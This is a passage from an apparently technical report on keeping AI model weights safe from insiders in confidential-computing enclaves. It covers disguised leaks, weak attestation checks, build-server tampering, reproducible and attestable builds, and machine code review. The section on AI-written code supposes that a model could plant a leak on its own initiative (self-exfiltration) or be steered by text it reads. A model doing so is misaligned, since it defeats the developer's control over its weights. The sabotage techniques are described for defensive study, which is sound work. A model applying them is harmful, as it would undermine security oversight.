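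The serving engine changes faster still. vLLM is the most widely used open-source engine, according to *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026). Its maintainers accepted 1,918 changes in June 2026, or 64 a day, and release a new version every two weeks. If a security reviewer spent half an hour on each change, June's changes would take 959 hours, or a month of full-time work for about six people. A frontier developer's own engine may change more slowly, since it supports fewer models and chips. But vLLM is still relevant, because Meta uses it inside the enclaves that summarise WhatsApp messages.

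Two security firms reviewed that WhatsApp service before launch, and their reports show how much of such a stack a professional review covers. The service protects users' messages rather than model weights, but it runs a language model in enclaves, and Meta asked the reviewers to treat its engineers as possible attackers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which six Trail of Bits consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks, including four on the code of the applications and virtual machine images. They did not review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware and drivers, or fully analyse the open-source software that ran the model. NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days on a separate assessment.

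Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of high severity, and Meta had fully fixed 16 by the final report. But the consultants did not review some of the largest parts of the stack, and they mostly looked for weaknesses that anyone could have introduced by accident. Neither firm tried to measure how often its reviewers would miss a leak that a colleague had planted.

### Why a deliberate leak is harder to find than a bug

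An insider can put a deliberate leak in a file that only one tired colleague reviews, whereas an accidental bug can appear anywhere, including in code that several people know well. The insider can also split the leak across two changes, made months apart, that each look harmless.

Accidental bugs also tend to show up as a crash or a wrong answer. vLLM has 266 automated test jobs, yet version 0.20.0 needed two emergency patches within days of its release in May 2026. One bug broke a model when it was split across several GPUs, and the other made a different model much slower on certain hardware. Luu says that the project had no process at the time for running those models end to end on that hardware, and that slowdowns rarely cause a crash. With a well-made leak, the server can still start, run at normal speed, give correct answers and pass its tests.

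A deliberate leak can be disguised as ordinary engineering. NVIDIA says that confidential computing doesn't prevent an application from logging its users' data, and someone writing the code could log a key in the same way. Hess and colleagues found a less obvious route in a script that copied configuration files into WhatsApp's enclaves. A single-letter option in the copy command told it to follow links to files elsewhere on the system. An attacker could have used it to copy the enclave's private keys to a place from which they might end up in the logs. A reviewer who saw that letter in a proposed change would probably assume that the author wanted the links to work.

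Crash reporting can hide a leak in a similar way. Engineers need to know why a server failed, so a program that saves part of its memory after a crash looks helpful. If the saved part contains the data key, D, the code's author only has to crash the program at the right moment and read the report.

A missing check is more deniable than added code because it leaves no suspicious line for a reviewer to find. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about the code inside an enclave that reads messages from the key service and from DNS servers. An attacker who controls the host delivering those messages could use an error in how they are handled to run their own code inside the enclave. A programmer could leave such an error on purpose and exploit it later from the host. If someone found the error, the programmer could call it a mistake, and that would be hard to disprove.

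WhatsApp's service contained a weakness of this type. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the enclave loaded settings from the host after the hardware had taken its measurement. One such setting can tell Linux to load an extra library into a program when it starts. An insider could have used it to load code that copied every message to a secret server, and attestation would still have succeeded. Meta now restricts which settings the host may supply and which characters they may contain. A deliberate weakness would have looked the same, though nothing suggests that this one was deliberate.

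A backdoor can also be a check that is slightly too weak. Hess and colleagues imagine an engineer who alters the program that starts the enclave so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. The altered program behaves normally in every ordinary test. The engineer then generates malicious start-up files until one happens to match on those 4 bytes, which takes about four billion attempts and is easy for a computer. In the system as they first saw it, an engineer could have swapped in the altered program without a second person's review, and they judged the change "highly unlikely to ever be discovered". (Meta has since tightened its build process. Whether the running binary matches the reviewed source is a separate problem.)

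Some leaks are in the weights file rather than the source code. WhatsApp's enclaves originally loaded model weights from pickle files, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. An engineer could have hidden code in them that would run when the enclave loaded the model. Meta's move to vLLM removed that way of loading weights, and safer formats hold only numbers. The consultants also considered a model trained to give unusually long answers, padded with invisible characters, whenever a prompt contains certain words. Anyone watching the encrypted traffic could then tell from the length of an answer which users had written about those subjects, even if a reviewer had read every line of the serving code and found nothing wrong.

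### An enclave with a login server

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used an enclave to test a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private safety questions, so that Google couldn't see the questions and the testers couldn't see the weights. Their paper, *Double Blind Evals*, gives a hypothetical example of a leak that needs no malicious code: an enclave that has its firewall switched off and runs an SSH server, the standard program for logging in to a Linux machine remotely.

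Attestation succeeds because the SSH server is part of the measured image. After the enclave decrypts the weights, an administrator logs in over the network and changes the running program or copies the weights out. The measurement is taken at launch, so a new attestation report may look the same as before.

A reviewer checking the SSH server's source would find a respected, well-tested program. The fault is that somebody included it in this image, and reviewers are likely to miss that if they read only the changes to the developer's own code. They also have to list everything in the finished image and ask what each item is for. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave's operating system needs its keyboard, mouse, screen and SSH access disabled, and that its applications may send out only what the task requires.

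Professional reviewers do find routes that could leak data. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, NCC Group found unnecessary network interfaces in WhatsApp's protected virtual machines, which a compromised host could have used to get data out. Checking for such interfaces is much easier than reading the whole stack. A developer can write a short list of permitted network connections and have an automated test reject any image that opens a connection not on the list.

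### What happens when the author is malicious

The best-known trial is the "hypocrite commits" study of the Linux kernel. A commit is a recorded change to source code, and a hypocrite commit fixes something minor while introducing a serious flaw. In August 2020, Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota sent a handful of patches to kernel maintainers under false names. They planned to wait for a maintainer to approve a flawed patch by email, then reveal the flaw and supply a correct version before anyone merged it. They concluded in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021) that a malicious contributor could realistically introduce memory errors into Linux.

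Kernel developers objected that the researchers had experimented on them without consent and wasted the time of people who were often volunteers. The university's ethics board had decided the study was not research on human subjects. In April 2021, after the same research group sent more poor patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

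The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board disputed the result. It investigated and reported that the maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch, and that one patch meant to be flawed was correct. Whichever account is right, the trial included too few patches to give a useful detection rate.

The board's wider investigation is more informative. Developers re-examined 435 earlier commits from the university and found 39 that were wrong and still needed fixing, plus 25 that had been wrong until someone else corrected them. So 64 of the commits, about 15 per cent, had passed normal review despite being faulty. Nearly all of these were probably honest mistakes. If reviewers miss that many accidental faults, a careful saboteur should have a reasonable chance of getting a deliberate one accepted, particularly if colleagues already trust the saboteur.

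A later experiment suggests that instructions to reviewers make a large difference. In *Less Is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review code that contained a vulnerability. Telling them to concentrate on security made them about eight times as likely to find it, and adding a security checklist helped little. The vulnerabilities were common types and hadn't been adapted to get past a particular reviewer, so the detection rates don't apply to sabotage. But the instruction is easy to give, and a laboratory should tell people who review enclave code to assume that the author wants to steal the weights. That is uncomfortable to assume about a colleague, but it is easier if the rule applies to everyone.

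NVIDIA puts less emphasis on source review. It says companies sharing a confidential deployment can usually agree on signed files, measured builds and permitted network paths without reading each other's proprietary source code, though it allows for source review where the stakes are high. That may be enough for two companies that each trust their own staff, but it leaves a gap for insider risk because the developer's own employees write the code and sign the files.

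### The key is much smaller than the weights

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and the developer stores each in one byte, so the weights take up 10¹² bytes. A hidden channel sends data out of the enclave at 1 megabyte (10⁶ bytes) a second. For the weights and for the 32-byte data key, the times are:

time for W = 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

time for D = 32 ÷ 10⁶ = 0.000032 seconds

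Compressing the weights to four bits each would halve the first figure. A monitoring system has days to detect a steady leak of one megabyte a second, and a strict limit on outbound data can make the theft take much longer. Under RAND's cap of 50 gigabytes a month for isolated networks, stealing the full weights would take 20 months.

No realistic limit on the enclave's output will prevent it from leaking the decryption key. The enclave could leak one bit with each answer by making the answer's length odd or even, so an observer would have the whole 256-bit key after 256 answers. Leaking the weights this way would take eight trillion answers, or about 22,000 years for a service that answers a million requests a day.

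A thief with the key still needs a copy of the encrypted weights, but that file never passes through the enclave's outgoing connection. Developers may be tempted to let many people read the file because it is encrypted.

A developer should therefore guard the encrypted files almost as carefully as the plaintext. It can restrict who may read them or transfer them out of storage in bulk, and raise an alarm when anyone other than an enclave host downloads a full copy. The people who write the enclave program shouldn't have access to that storage. Old encrypted copies and backups need the same care, because a leaked key can decrypt every copy encrypted with it.

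Splitting the weights into pieces with separate keys doesn't help much, because a thousand 32-byte keys total 32 kilobytes, which can still leak out in a fraction of a second.

Since the enclave needs the key D only while it loads the model, the program can also erase D before answering the first user. A leak hidden in the request-handling code would then have no key to send and would have to send the weights themselves, which the traffic limit guards against. Erasing D helps only if the request-handling code can't run, or read the same memory, while D is still there.

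### Making the reviewable part smaller

If the generic loader in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design had 5,000 lines, one person could read it in ten hours at 500 lines an hour, or in 100 hours at a tenth of that speed. The hypothetical laboratory could have five people read every line independently, and do so again after each change.

A small loader is not enough if it shares an enclave with the serving engine and everything runs with the same privileges. Leaking code in the engine could then read D from the loader's memory. Melara, Freedman and Bowman (2019) address this problem in *EnclaveDom* for the older type of enclave that protects a single process. They observe that any third-party library inside such an enclave can normally read all of its memory.

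EnclaveDom divides the enclave's memory into compartments. The developer writes a policy file that lists each sensitive piece of data, such as a cryptographic key, and the functions that may use it. At launch, the system puts each piece in a compartment and marks its memory pages with one of 16 hardware tags. A processor register records which tags the running code may read or write. When an authorised function starts, EnclaveDom gives it access to its compartment, which no other function can access. The prototype applied this to the operating-system layer inside an enclave, protecting that layer's internal records from the application above it.

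A developer could put the key that decrypts the model weights in a compartment that only the decryption function may open. A logging library or a parser elsewhere in the program would then fail if it tried to read the key. The tags that enforce the compartment apply to the processor's memory, however, so they wouldn't protect weights that are already on the GPU.

EnclaveDom is designed for a well-meaning developer who imports code that may be unsafe. It gives much less protection against a malicious developer, who writes the policy file and can add their own function to the list. It also doesn't try to stop attackers who take control of the program's flow. On Intel processors an ordinary program can change the register that governs the tags, so hostile code that reaches the right instruction could open a compartment for itself. The policy file still helps reviewers, because a new function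 that needs access to the key is far easier to notice in a short file than in a million lines of engine code.

Separate enclaves give a firmer boundary. The KMS could release D only to a small enclave that runs the loader, which would decrypt the weights and send them over an encrypted connection to a larger enclave that runs the engine. The engine's authors could still leak the weights but not the key, so a useful theft would require leaking about a terabyte instead of 32 bytes. This is a good reason to separate the loader from the engine even if nobody can review the engine properly. However, the separation would require more engineering, slow down loading and add a second program to attest.

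Removing software takes less work than reviewing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries that the enclave needs. Hess and colleagues show how to do the same for the kernel, with a tool that finds drivers that accept data from the host. In WhatsApp's kernel, the tool found a driver for one brand of network switch that the enclave had no apparent reason to use. The consultants recommend disabling such drivers and keeping a list of approved devices. Each removal leaves less code to review and fewer places to hide a leak, though the remaining inference engine will still be large.

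Trask and colleagues propose letting a model's owner hide part of its inference code from reviewers if the enclave guarantees that the hidden part calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The list could include PyTorch's addition function, for example, but nothing that opens a network connection. A developer might impose the same restriction on the people who write its inference engine. Reviewers would then check the list and the program that enforces it instead of every line of the engine.

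The idea is promising for ordinary model code but harder to apply to a fast commercial engine, which often contains handwritten GPU code. That code isn't on any standard list, so someone would have to review it before approving it. The model's answers must also leave the enclave, and approved arithmetic could still hide a few bits of the weights in them. Leaking the whole model this way would take far too long, and an engine that never had access to the key couldn't leak it.

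Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent many of the errors that let an attacker run code through a badly handled message, including the type of flaw in the hypocrite commits study. This makes sabotage harder to pass off as a mistake, because the author has to write code that openly does the wrong thing. An author can still write a Rust program that sends the key to a log. Most of the existing stack is also far from being rewritten in a memory-safe language. By sk's count, Linux 7.2-rc1 had about 114,000 lines of Rust, or 0.35 per cent of its code. A new loader has no old code to convert, so there is little reason to write it in anything else.

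Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reported such a proof for an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took around 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. A wealthy laboratory could verify a loader of similar size, especially now that AI models can help write proofs, but it could not verify PyTorch or a full Linux kernel.

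A proof also needs the right specification. For the loader, it could state that D affects only the decryption of the weights. An equally simple rule for the engine, that nothing leaving the enclave may depend on the weights, would block every answer, because the model's answers depend on its weights. The engine's specification would have to distinguish legitimate answers from answers that also carry hidden information, and nobody has a good general definition of the difference. A proof about the loader is therefore worth paying for, but the engine will need traffic limits and separation for the foreseeable future.

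### When AI models write the code

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. The company measured this itself, and it didn't say what share of enclave code the models wrote. If enclave code resembles the rest, the author of a change may well be a model rather than an employee.

An engineer who wants a leak could ask a model to write it in pieces, each with an innocent explanation, and blame the model if someone notices. A model might also plant a leak without being asked, a form of the self-exfiltration Anthropic considers in its risk report. An outsider might influence the model through text it reads while working, such as a comment in a public library. In all three cases, the change may appear in the records under the same engineer's name, whether or not that engineer is honest. The developer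 would need to keep the model's instructions and the material it read, as well as the finished code, to work out what had happened.

Models also write code faster than people can read it, so people will probably examine a smaller share of it closely. A laboratory could prevent this for its loader and attestation client by requiring a person to write them, or at least to explain every line to another person. This would slow the laboratory very little, because that code is only 5,000 lines long and rarely changes.

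AI models can also review code, and in 2025 their results were useful but erratic. The security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model on a flaw he already knew about in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. Given about 3,300 relevant lines, the model found the flaw in 8 of 100 attempts and raised false alarms in 28. Like human reviewers, it found the search harder with more code. Given about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw once in 100 attempts, although it also discovered a serious one that Heelan hadn't known about.

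The US defence research agency DARPA ran a larger test, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Its organisers planted vulnerabilities in real open-source software, and the finalists' automated systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. This shows that software can find flaws planted on purpose. However, the systems generally proved a flaw by producing an input that triggered an automated error detector, and a line of code that writes a key to a log does not trigger one.

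In early 2026, AI models were better at finding ordinary bugs than sabotage. Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. When the software company Quesma hid backdoors in compiled programs and gave several models tools to examine them, the same model did best, finding about half. Models also often reported backdoors in clean programs. Source code is easier to read than compiled programs, and newer models are stronger, so a laboratory today should find more than half. Luu reports that a bot used in everyday work on vLLM investigates newly failing tests each night and correctly identifies the failure and the change responsible about 70 per cent of the time. However, the bot starts from a failed test, which a hidden leak would not provide.

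Machine review of a small loader is cheap to repeat, which is a large advantage. If each attempt had an independent 8 per cent chance of finding a leak, as in Heelan's test, 30 attempts would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.92³⁰). They would also produce eight or nine false alarms, which an engineer could check in a day or two. Real attempts by the same model are not independent, because it may miss the same things every time, so some attempts should use a different developer's model.

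A malicious author with access to the laboratory's reviewing model can also repeat the review, testing different versions of the leak until the model misses one, then submitting that version. The laboratory can make this harder by denying authors access to the exact model and instructions used in the final review, and by logging the trial runs of anyone who works on enclave code. Whether to let the reviewing model approve changes without a person is a question about the division of duties.

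## How can anyone tell that the running binary came from the reviewed source?

Reviewers read source code, but an enclave runs a binary, and the measurement in the key release policy is a hash of that binary. A compiler, a linker and packaging scripts turn the source into the binary on a build server. Anyone who controls that server can produce a leaking program from source code that contains no leak. Code review won't reveal the leak because reviewers don't examine the binary, and attestation won't reveal it because it only checks that the binary's hash matches the one in the policy.

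Somebody independent can rebuild the program from the reviewed source and check that it produces the same measurement as the running binary. Alternatively, the developer can run the build inside an enclave and have the hardware sign a record of its inputs and outputs. Both methods are practical for a small loader, but they lose much of their value if the people who run the build also control the check.

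### What a build administrator can do

A build administrator can swap a source file after the build server has fetched it from the repository, then put the original back once the compiler has read it. They can also change the compiler's settings, add a library, or edit the finished binary. None of these changes appear in the repository where the reviewers work.

The best-known case is the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, whose software many companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers broke into the company's build server and installed a program called SUNSPOT. It replaced one source file during the build, which put a backdoor in the update that SolarWinds distributed to its customers. The repository never changed, and investigators found the alteration only by examining the build machines. The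 attackers were outsiders who had to break in and stay hidden, whereas a build administrator already has access and ordinary reasons to log in.

Crăciun, Felber and colleagues (2020), in *Malware in the SGX supply chain*, showed that the same kind of attack works on enclaves. They used SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting a single process. Before an SGX enclave can go into production, a signing program reads the binary, computes its measurement and prepares that measurement for signature. The researchers assumed an attacker who could run malware on the machine where this happens. Their malware works in three steps:

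1. It watches the running processes until the signing program starts, then suspends it.
2. It edits the enclave's binary. It finds the table of functions that outside software may call, and inserts a jump from one of them to malicious code hidden in unused parts of the file.
3. It lets the signing program continue, which then measures the altered binary.

The signature is genuine and the measurement is accurate, so every later check succeeds. In one test, the altered enclave copied its internal data to memory that the host could read. In another, the researchers changed Intel's own example of remote attestation so that the enclave replaced the name "John" with "Lary" in a decrypted payment message, and attestation still succeeded. Finding and pausing the signing program added 8.5 milliseconds on Linux and 1.2 on Windows, a delay that nobody would notice. (The time needed to edit the binary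 depends on the attack, and they didn't include it.)

Intel also offers a two-step procedure in which the build server prepares the measurement and a separate facility signs it. This keeps the signing key off the build server but doesn't stop the attack, because the measurement the facility receives already covers the malicious code.

The same thing could happen with a virtual machine image or an AWS enclave. If a build administrator at the hypothetical laboratory alters the program before the packaging tool computes its measurement, the policy administrators will receive the hash of the altered program. If the policy names a signer instead of a hash, the signers will receive the altered program. If both groups approve releases without checking where the binary came from, the build administrator doesn't need an accomplice in either.

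### Rebuilding the program independently

With a reproducible build, anyone who has the same inputs gets the same binary, down to the last bit. The inputs include much more than the developer's own code. Write S for the source, L for the libraries it depends on, T for the toolchain, E for the build settings and environment, and H for the hash function that gives the measurement m:

image = build(S, L, T, E)

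m = H(image)

To make m repeatable, the developer has to fix all four inputs. S is one commit in the repository. L is usually a lockfile, which lists the version and hash of every library. T means exact versions of the compiler and packaging tools, and E covers compiler options, environment variables and the build operating system.

Even then, small accidents can change the output. The table lists common ones, drawn mostly from a study of enclave builds described below.

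| What varies | How it gets into the binary | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The compiler or an archive tool records when it ran | Set a fixed time |
| Paths | The compiler records the directory that held the source | Use a fixed directory, or tell the compiler to replace the path |
| File order | The file system lists the same files in a different order | Sort the list |
| Randomness | The compiler invents random identifiers, or a program reads memory that nobody has initialised | Fix the random seed and correct the program |
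| Secrets | The build inserts a private key, a new certificate or a signature | Add it after the build, once attestation has succeeded |

Secrets used in a build are the hardest obstacle to reproducing it. Hugenroth and colleagues give the example of phone firmware that contains a signed boot loader. Common signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so the signature changes with every build, and making that number predictable can reveal the signing key. Some newer methods avoid this problem, but an independent rebuilder still can't reproduce the signature without the key.

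The laboratory could check each release as follows:

1. A rebuilder, who has no control over the build server, takes the approved commit directly from the repository.
2. The rebuilder compiles it on a separate machine with the listed libraries, tools and settings.
3. The rebuilder computes the new image's measurement, m′, with the same tool that the build team used.
4. If m′ equals m, the measurement that the build team has proposed, a policy administrator may add m to the key release policy. If the policy names a signer, the signer waits for the same result.

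A match means the two images are identical, because finding two different images with the same hash is infeasible. A mismatch doesn't reveal the cause, since a forgotten timestamp and a backdoor both produce a completely different hash. If harmless mismatches are common, people will get used to approving them, so the laboratory needs a build that matches every time and a rule that any mismatch stops the release. The comparison also has to come before the policy edit, because even a day later a malicious program may already have the key.

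Muto and Suzaki (2026) point out in *Attestable Build Chain* that a reproducible build verifies only that the outputs match, not what ran during the build. An uncompromised rebuild would still expose a leak that one administrator added on one server. The limitation matters more when every rebuild uses the same corrupted tool, which the next section covers.

Making large software reproducible can take a lot of work. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image, according to Hugenroth and colleagues. The share of Debian packages that could not be reproduced fell from 6.1 per cent in the 2017 release to 2.0 per cent in the 2023 release. An enclave image needs only a small fraction of Debian's packages, and a small loader needs fewer still.

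### How many enclave projects pass the test?

Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to rebuild existing enclave software. They collected 115 active projects from a public list of open-source SGX software and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. Testing a project required both its source code and a reference, meaning a published measurement or a released binary from which to compute one. Only 27 projects had both. Of the other 88, 59 had source code but no reference, 7 had a reference but no source code, and 22 had neither.

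The researchers followed the public instructions for the 27 projects. They could compile 25, and seven gave the right measurement. They then contacted the developers of the other 20, and three more projects matched once their developers had supplied unpublished information. For CCF, a Microsoft framework for confidential applications, the missing detail was the name of the directory where Microsoft's server had built the program. For Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs inside SGX, it was most of the build environment. The researchers had followed the documentation and used Ubuntu, but the official build had used Debian.

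The researchers could test 27 of the 115 projects, and 10 were reproducible. That is 37 per cent of the projects tested and 8.7 per cent of all 115.

They found the cause of six of the 17 remaining failures. Two projects relied on software that was no longer available, and one had dependencies that its own developers couldn't fully identify. Two created a new security certificate during every build. The last was Secret Network, a blockchain platform whose users are supposed to be able to run contracts that nobody else can view. Its developers confirmed that the SGX version includes a signature made with an undisclosed key, so users can read the source but can't confirm that it matches the program handling their data. (The researchers did reproduce a newer version for AMD processors.)

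In the other 11 cases, the developers didn't reply. The researchers investigated two of these projects themselves but couldn't find the full cause. One, Mystikos, gave different results depending on the build directory and file system type. The researchers recovered the original directory name from the released binary and tried again, but the hash still didn't match.

All 31 academic projects failed, which is unsurprising for research prototypes. Among the 84 others, success varied with the main build system:

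| Main build system | Projects | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazel, Nix or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| None specified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

Bazel, Nix and Yocto make developers specify exact versions of a build's inputs. Docker packages a program together with its libraries, but a Dockerfile (the recipe for the package) can still download whatever version is newest that day. The differences in the table are statistically significant (p = 0.012), but they don't prove that switching to Nix would make a project reproducible. Teams that choose Nix probably cared about reproducibility already, and seven projects is a very small group.

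SGX also accounts for 95 of the 115 projects in the sample, whereas large models are more likely to run in a confidential virtual machine based on AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. Wilde and colleagues reproduced 4 of the 15 SEV-SNP projects and none of the three TDX projects, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference between the technologies. One developer told them that the amount of software in these virtual machines makes reproducibility "virtually impossible to guarantee". That seems too pessimistic given the four successes, although none of them was a full AI inference stack.

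Meta is working on reproducible builds for one large component of such a stack, the Linux kernel. *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (Lilly, 2026), a talk proposal for an October conference, describes a proof of concept for rebuilding, bit for bit, the kernel that runs in WhatsApp's enclaves. The aim is to let WhatsApp, an auditor or another outside reviewer compute the expected hash from the source. The GPU software and the serving engine would still need to be reproduced.

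Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX projects, half of them academics. Only one said reproducibility was a priority, and that developer's team would not release a build that failed its reproducibility test. Eight said it had little or no priority. Six complained of limited control over the build environment, which in large organisations often belongs to another team. Seven initially took "reproducible" to mean that others could repeat a project's published results, so some may never have considered whether anyone could reproduce the binary.

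Making builds reproducible didn't take much effort for the few who had done it. One team assigned a full-time employee for five or six weeks, and another estimated that reproducibility had taken 5 to 10 per cent of its development effort over several years. Twelve volunteers can't establish how much effort is typical, but even several times these amounts would be small for a frontier developer. The study is therefore better evidence of how little enclave developers have been willing to do than of what a determined one could achieve. A laboratory checking its own loader also has the source code, directory names and build settings that outsiders usually lacked.

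### Building inside an enclave

Hugenroth and colleagues propose a method that works even when the output changes from one build to the next. They call it an attestable build. The verifier doesn't repeat the build, and instead checks a record that an enclave produced while the build was running. With C for the hash of the source code and A for the hash of the finished file (the artefact), it works like this:

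1. The host starts a new enclave from a publicly known builder image, and the hardware records the image's measurement, b.
2. A small supervising program inside the enclave opens a sandbox, a restricted area that the project's own code can't leave. A tool in the sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their hash, C. The supervisor accepts this value only once, before any of the project's code has run.
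3. The build runs inside the sandbox, and the sandbox then reports the hash A.
4. The supervisor asks the hardware to sign b, C and A together.
5. The verifier checks the hardware's signature, then checks that b belongs to an accepted builder, that C matches the reviewed source, and that A matches the file they have received.

The sandbox is essential because a build runs scripts and tools that the project supplies. The hardware measures the enclave only at startup, so without the sandbox, a malicious build script could alter the supervisor and put a false source hash in the record. The build can falsify A, but this doesn't help an attacker because the verifier hashes the received file independently.

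The researchers built a prototype on AWS enclaves and tested it on software that is hard to reproduce, including five Debian packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible. The prototype also compiled the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler without changes to their source code or build scripts. Starting the enclave took 42 seconds on average. The builds took 1 hour 34 minutes in total, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes outside an enclave, an increase of 14 per cent. A stronger sandbox raised the total to 2 hours 14 minutes. These delays are minor for a program that the laboratory releases every two weeks.

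They also used Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, to search a formal model of the design for ways to tamper undetected, and found none. The model assumes that the enclave works and that the verifier knows the right builder measurement. An attack that breaks the enclave's secrecy may not matter here, because the build record has to be accurate but not secret. To falsify a build, an attacker would have to interfere with it while it was running or forge the hardware's signature.

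AWS KMS compares measurements but doesn't read build records, so a person or another program has to check the record before the new measurement enters the key release policy. *Attestable Audit* (2026) adapts the record for this check by including the finished program's measurement alongside hashes of the source and build settings. The verifier sees these hashes but not the source or the binary, so a developer can get outside checks without publishing its code.

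### Kettle, and who vouches for the builder

Kettle is an open-source system for attestable builds from the company Confidential.ai. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe their own product, so the paper is better evidence of how the design works than of how well it resists attack. Kettle builds software in confidential virtual machines on AMD or Intel processors, and it records the inputs in more detail than the prototype from Hugenroth and colleagues:

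1. Kettle hashes the source commit, the lockfile, each library and each build tool. It combines these hashes in pairs, then combines the results, until one remains. This final hash, the root of a Merkle tree, changes if any input changes.
2. The processor measures the virtual machine as it starts, including its firmware, kernel, start-up options and the copy of Kettle inside it.
3. Kettle runs the build, hashes the output files, and writes a provenance document P that lists the inputs, the outputs and the root hash.
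4. The processor signs a report that contains the machine's measurement and a 64-byte field. Kettle fills half of the field with the SHA-256 hash of P and the rest with a random number from whoever requested the build. The random number prevents somebody from passing off an old report as new.

A verifier then makes three checks:

- the signature leads back to AMD or Intel, the virtual machine's measurement is on a list of accepted Kettle releases, and the random number is correct;
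- the hash of P matches the one in the signed report;
- the hash of the received program matches the one in P.

Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox, which is a serious gap for insider risk. Build scripts run in the same virtual machine as the program that writes P, so a malicious script that gained enough control over the machine could make Kettle record false hashes, and the processor would still sign the result. Arko and Asad list the sandbox as future work. Until then, a laboratory should review build scripts as strictly as the enclave program.

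Both systems depend on a list of accepted builders, and somebody has to decide that the first builder image is safe. If the developer relied on another attestable build to decide this, it would have to trust that build's builder, and so on. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend a reproducible build for the first image, starting from as little existing code as possible. Their prototype doesn't provide a fully verified image, and they regard producing one as mainly an engineering task. Arko and Asad say that every Kettle release and its virtual machine image are reproducible, so anyone can rebuild them and check the measurement before adding it to their list.

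Attestable builds therefore still need a reproducible build, but only of the builder. The builder may stay the same for months while the programs it compiles change every week. The prototype's own code is short enough for reviewers to read properly, at under 5,000 lines, but its image also contains an operating system and compilers.

The two methods also work well together. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build in enclaves from different hardware vendors. If the results are identical, a verifier needs only one of the vendors to be trustworthy and doesn't have to know which one.

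### What other evidence leaves to trust

Another way to check a binary's origin is to compare it with the source, using software that looks for similar functions in both. Ron and Monperrus (2026) explain in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* that such tools can show only that a match is likely. This may be enough to identify an old library inside an unfamiliar program, but it is poor protection against an insider, who can add a few instructions to a large binary and leave almost everything else the same.

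SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for build records. Level 1 requires a record of how the software was built, which may be unsigned. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep its signing keys out of reach of the build's own steps. Level 3 stops a programmer from forging a record through a build script, but the administrators of a laboratory's build service could still forge one.

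Hugenroth and colleagues propose a level 4 for reproducible and attestable builds that would address this. Arko and Asad claim that Kettle meets level 3, with hardware enforcement. Their claim is hard to accept in full because Kettle writes its record in the same virtual machine that runs the project's build.

Zero-knowledge compilation replaces trust in hardware with a mathematical proof. Ron and Monperrus ran a small C compiler inside a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof of every computation it performs. The proof shows that a particular compiler turned a particular source file into a particular output. They tested 200 randomly generated programs and 52 files from two cryptographic libraries. The system produced valid proofs for all of them, and rejected the researchers' attempts to swap the compiler, the source or the output.

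The method is far too slow for an inference stack. The median compile time for the random programs rose from 0.009 seconds to 79 seconds, about 8,600 times as long. At that ratio, a one-hour build would take nearly a year. Checking a proof took about 50 seconds, so a verifier who had the compiler could have recompiled the file much faster. The prototype handles only single files, uses a teaching compiler of about 10,000 lines, and outputs assembly code, which other tools still have to turn into a finished program. It could eventually suit a very small loader if proof systems keep getting faster.

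| Evidence | What it shows | What a verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between binary and source | The two probably correspond | That the tool would notice a small malicious change |
| SLSA level 3 record | A hardened service says how it built the program | The service and its administrators |
| Reproducible build | A second build gave the same bytes | At least one rebuilder and their machine |
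| Attestable build | An accepted builder turned this source into this binary | The enclave's manufacturer and the builder image |
| Zero-knowledge compilation | An agreed compiler turned this source into this output | The proof system and the software that implements it |

None of the five can detect a leak that is already in the source. An attestable build would compile the leak like any other code and record which commit contained it.

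### When one company writes, builds and checks the code

Most work on reproducible builds assumes that the developer and the verifier are different parties. For example, a messaging company builds the program, and its users or an auditor rebuild it. A frontier developer protecting its weights from its own staff writes, builds and verifies the program itself. A talk at FOSDEM (2024), an open-source software conference, made the general point that a software vendor can supply the reference value of a malicious binary, and that a company that avoids this by building everything from source becomes the remaining vendor that others must trust.

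Being a single company does make the technical work easier. Without publishing anything, the laboratory can require every team to use the same tools, keep copies of every library, and give its rebuilders the details that Wilde and colleagues had to request by email.

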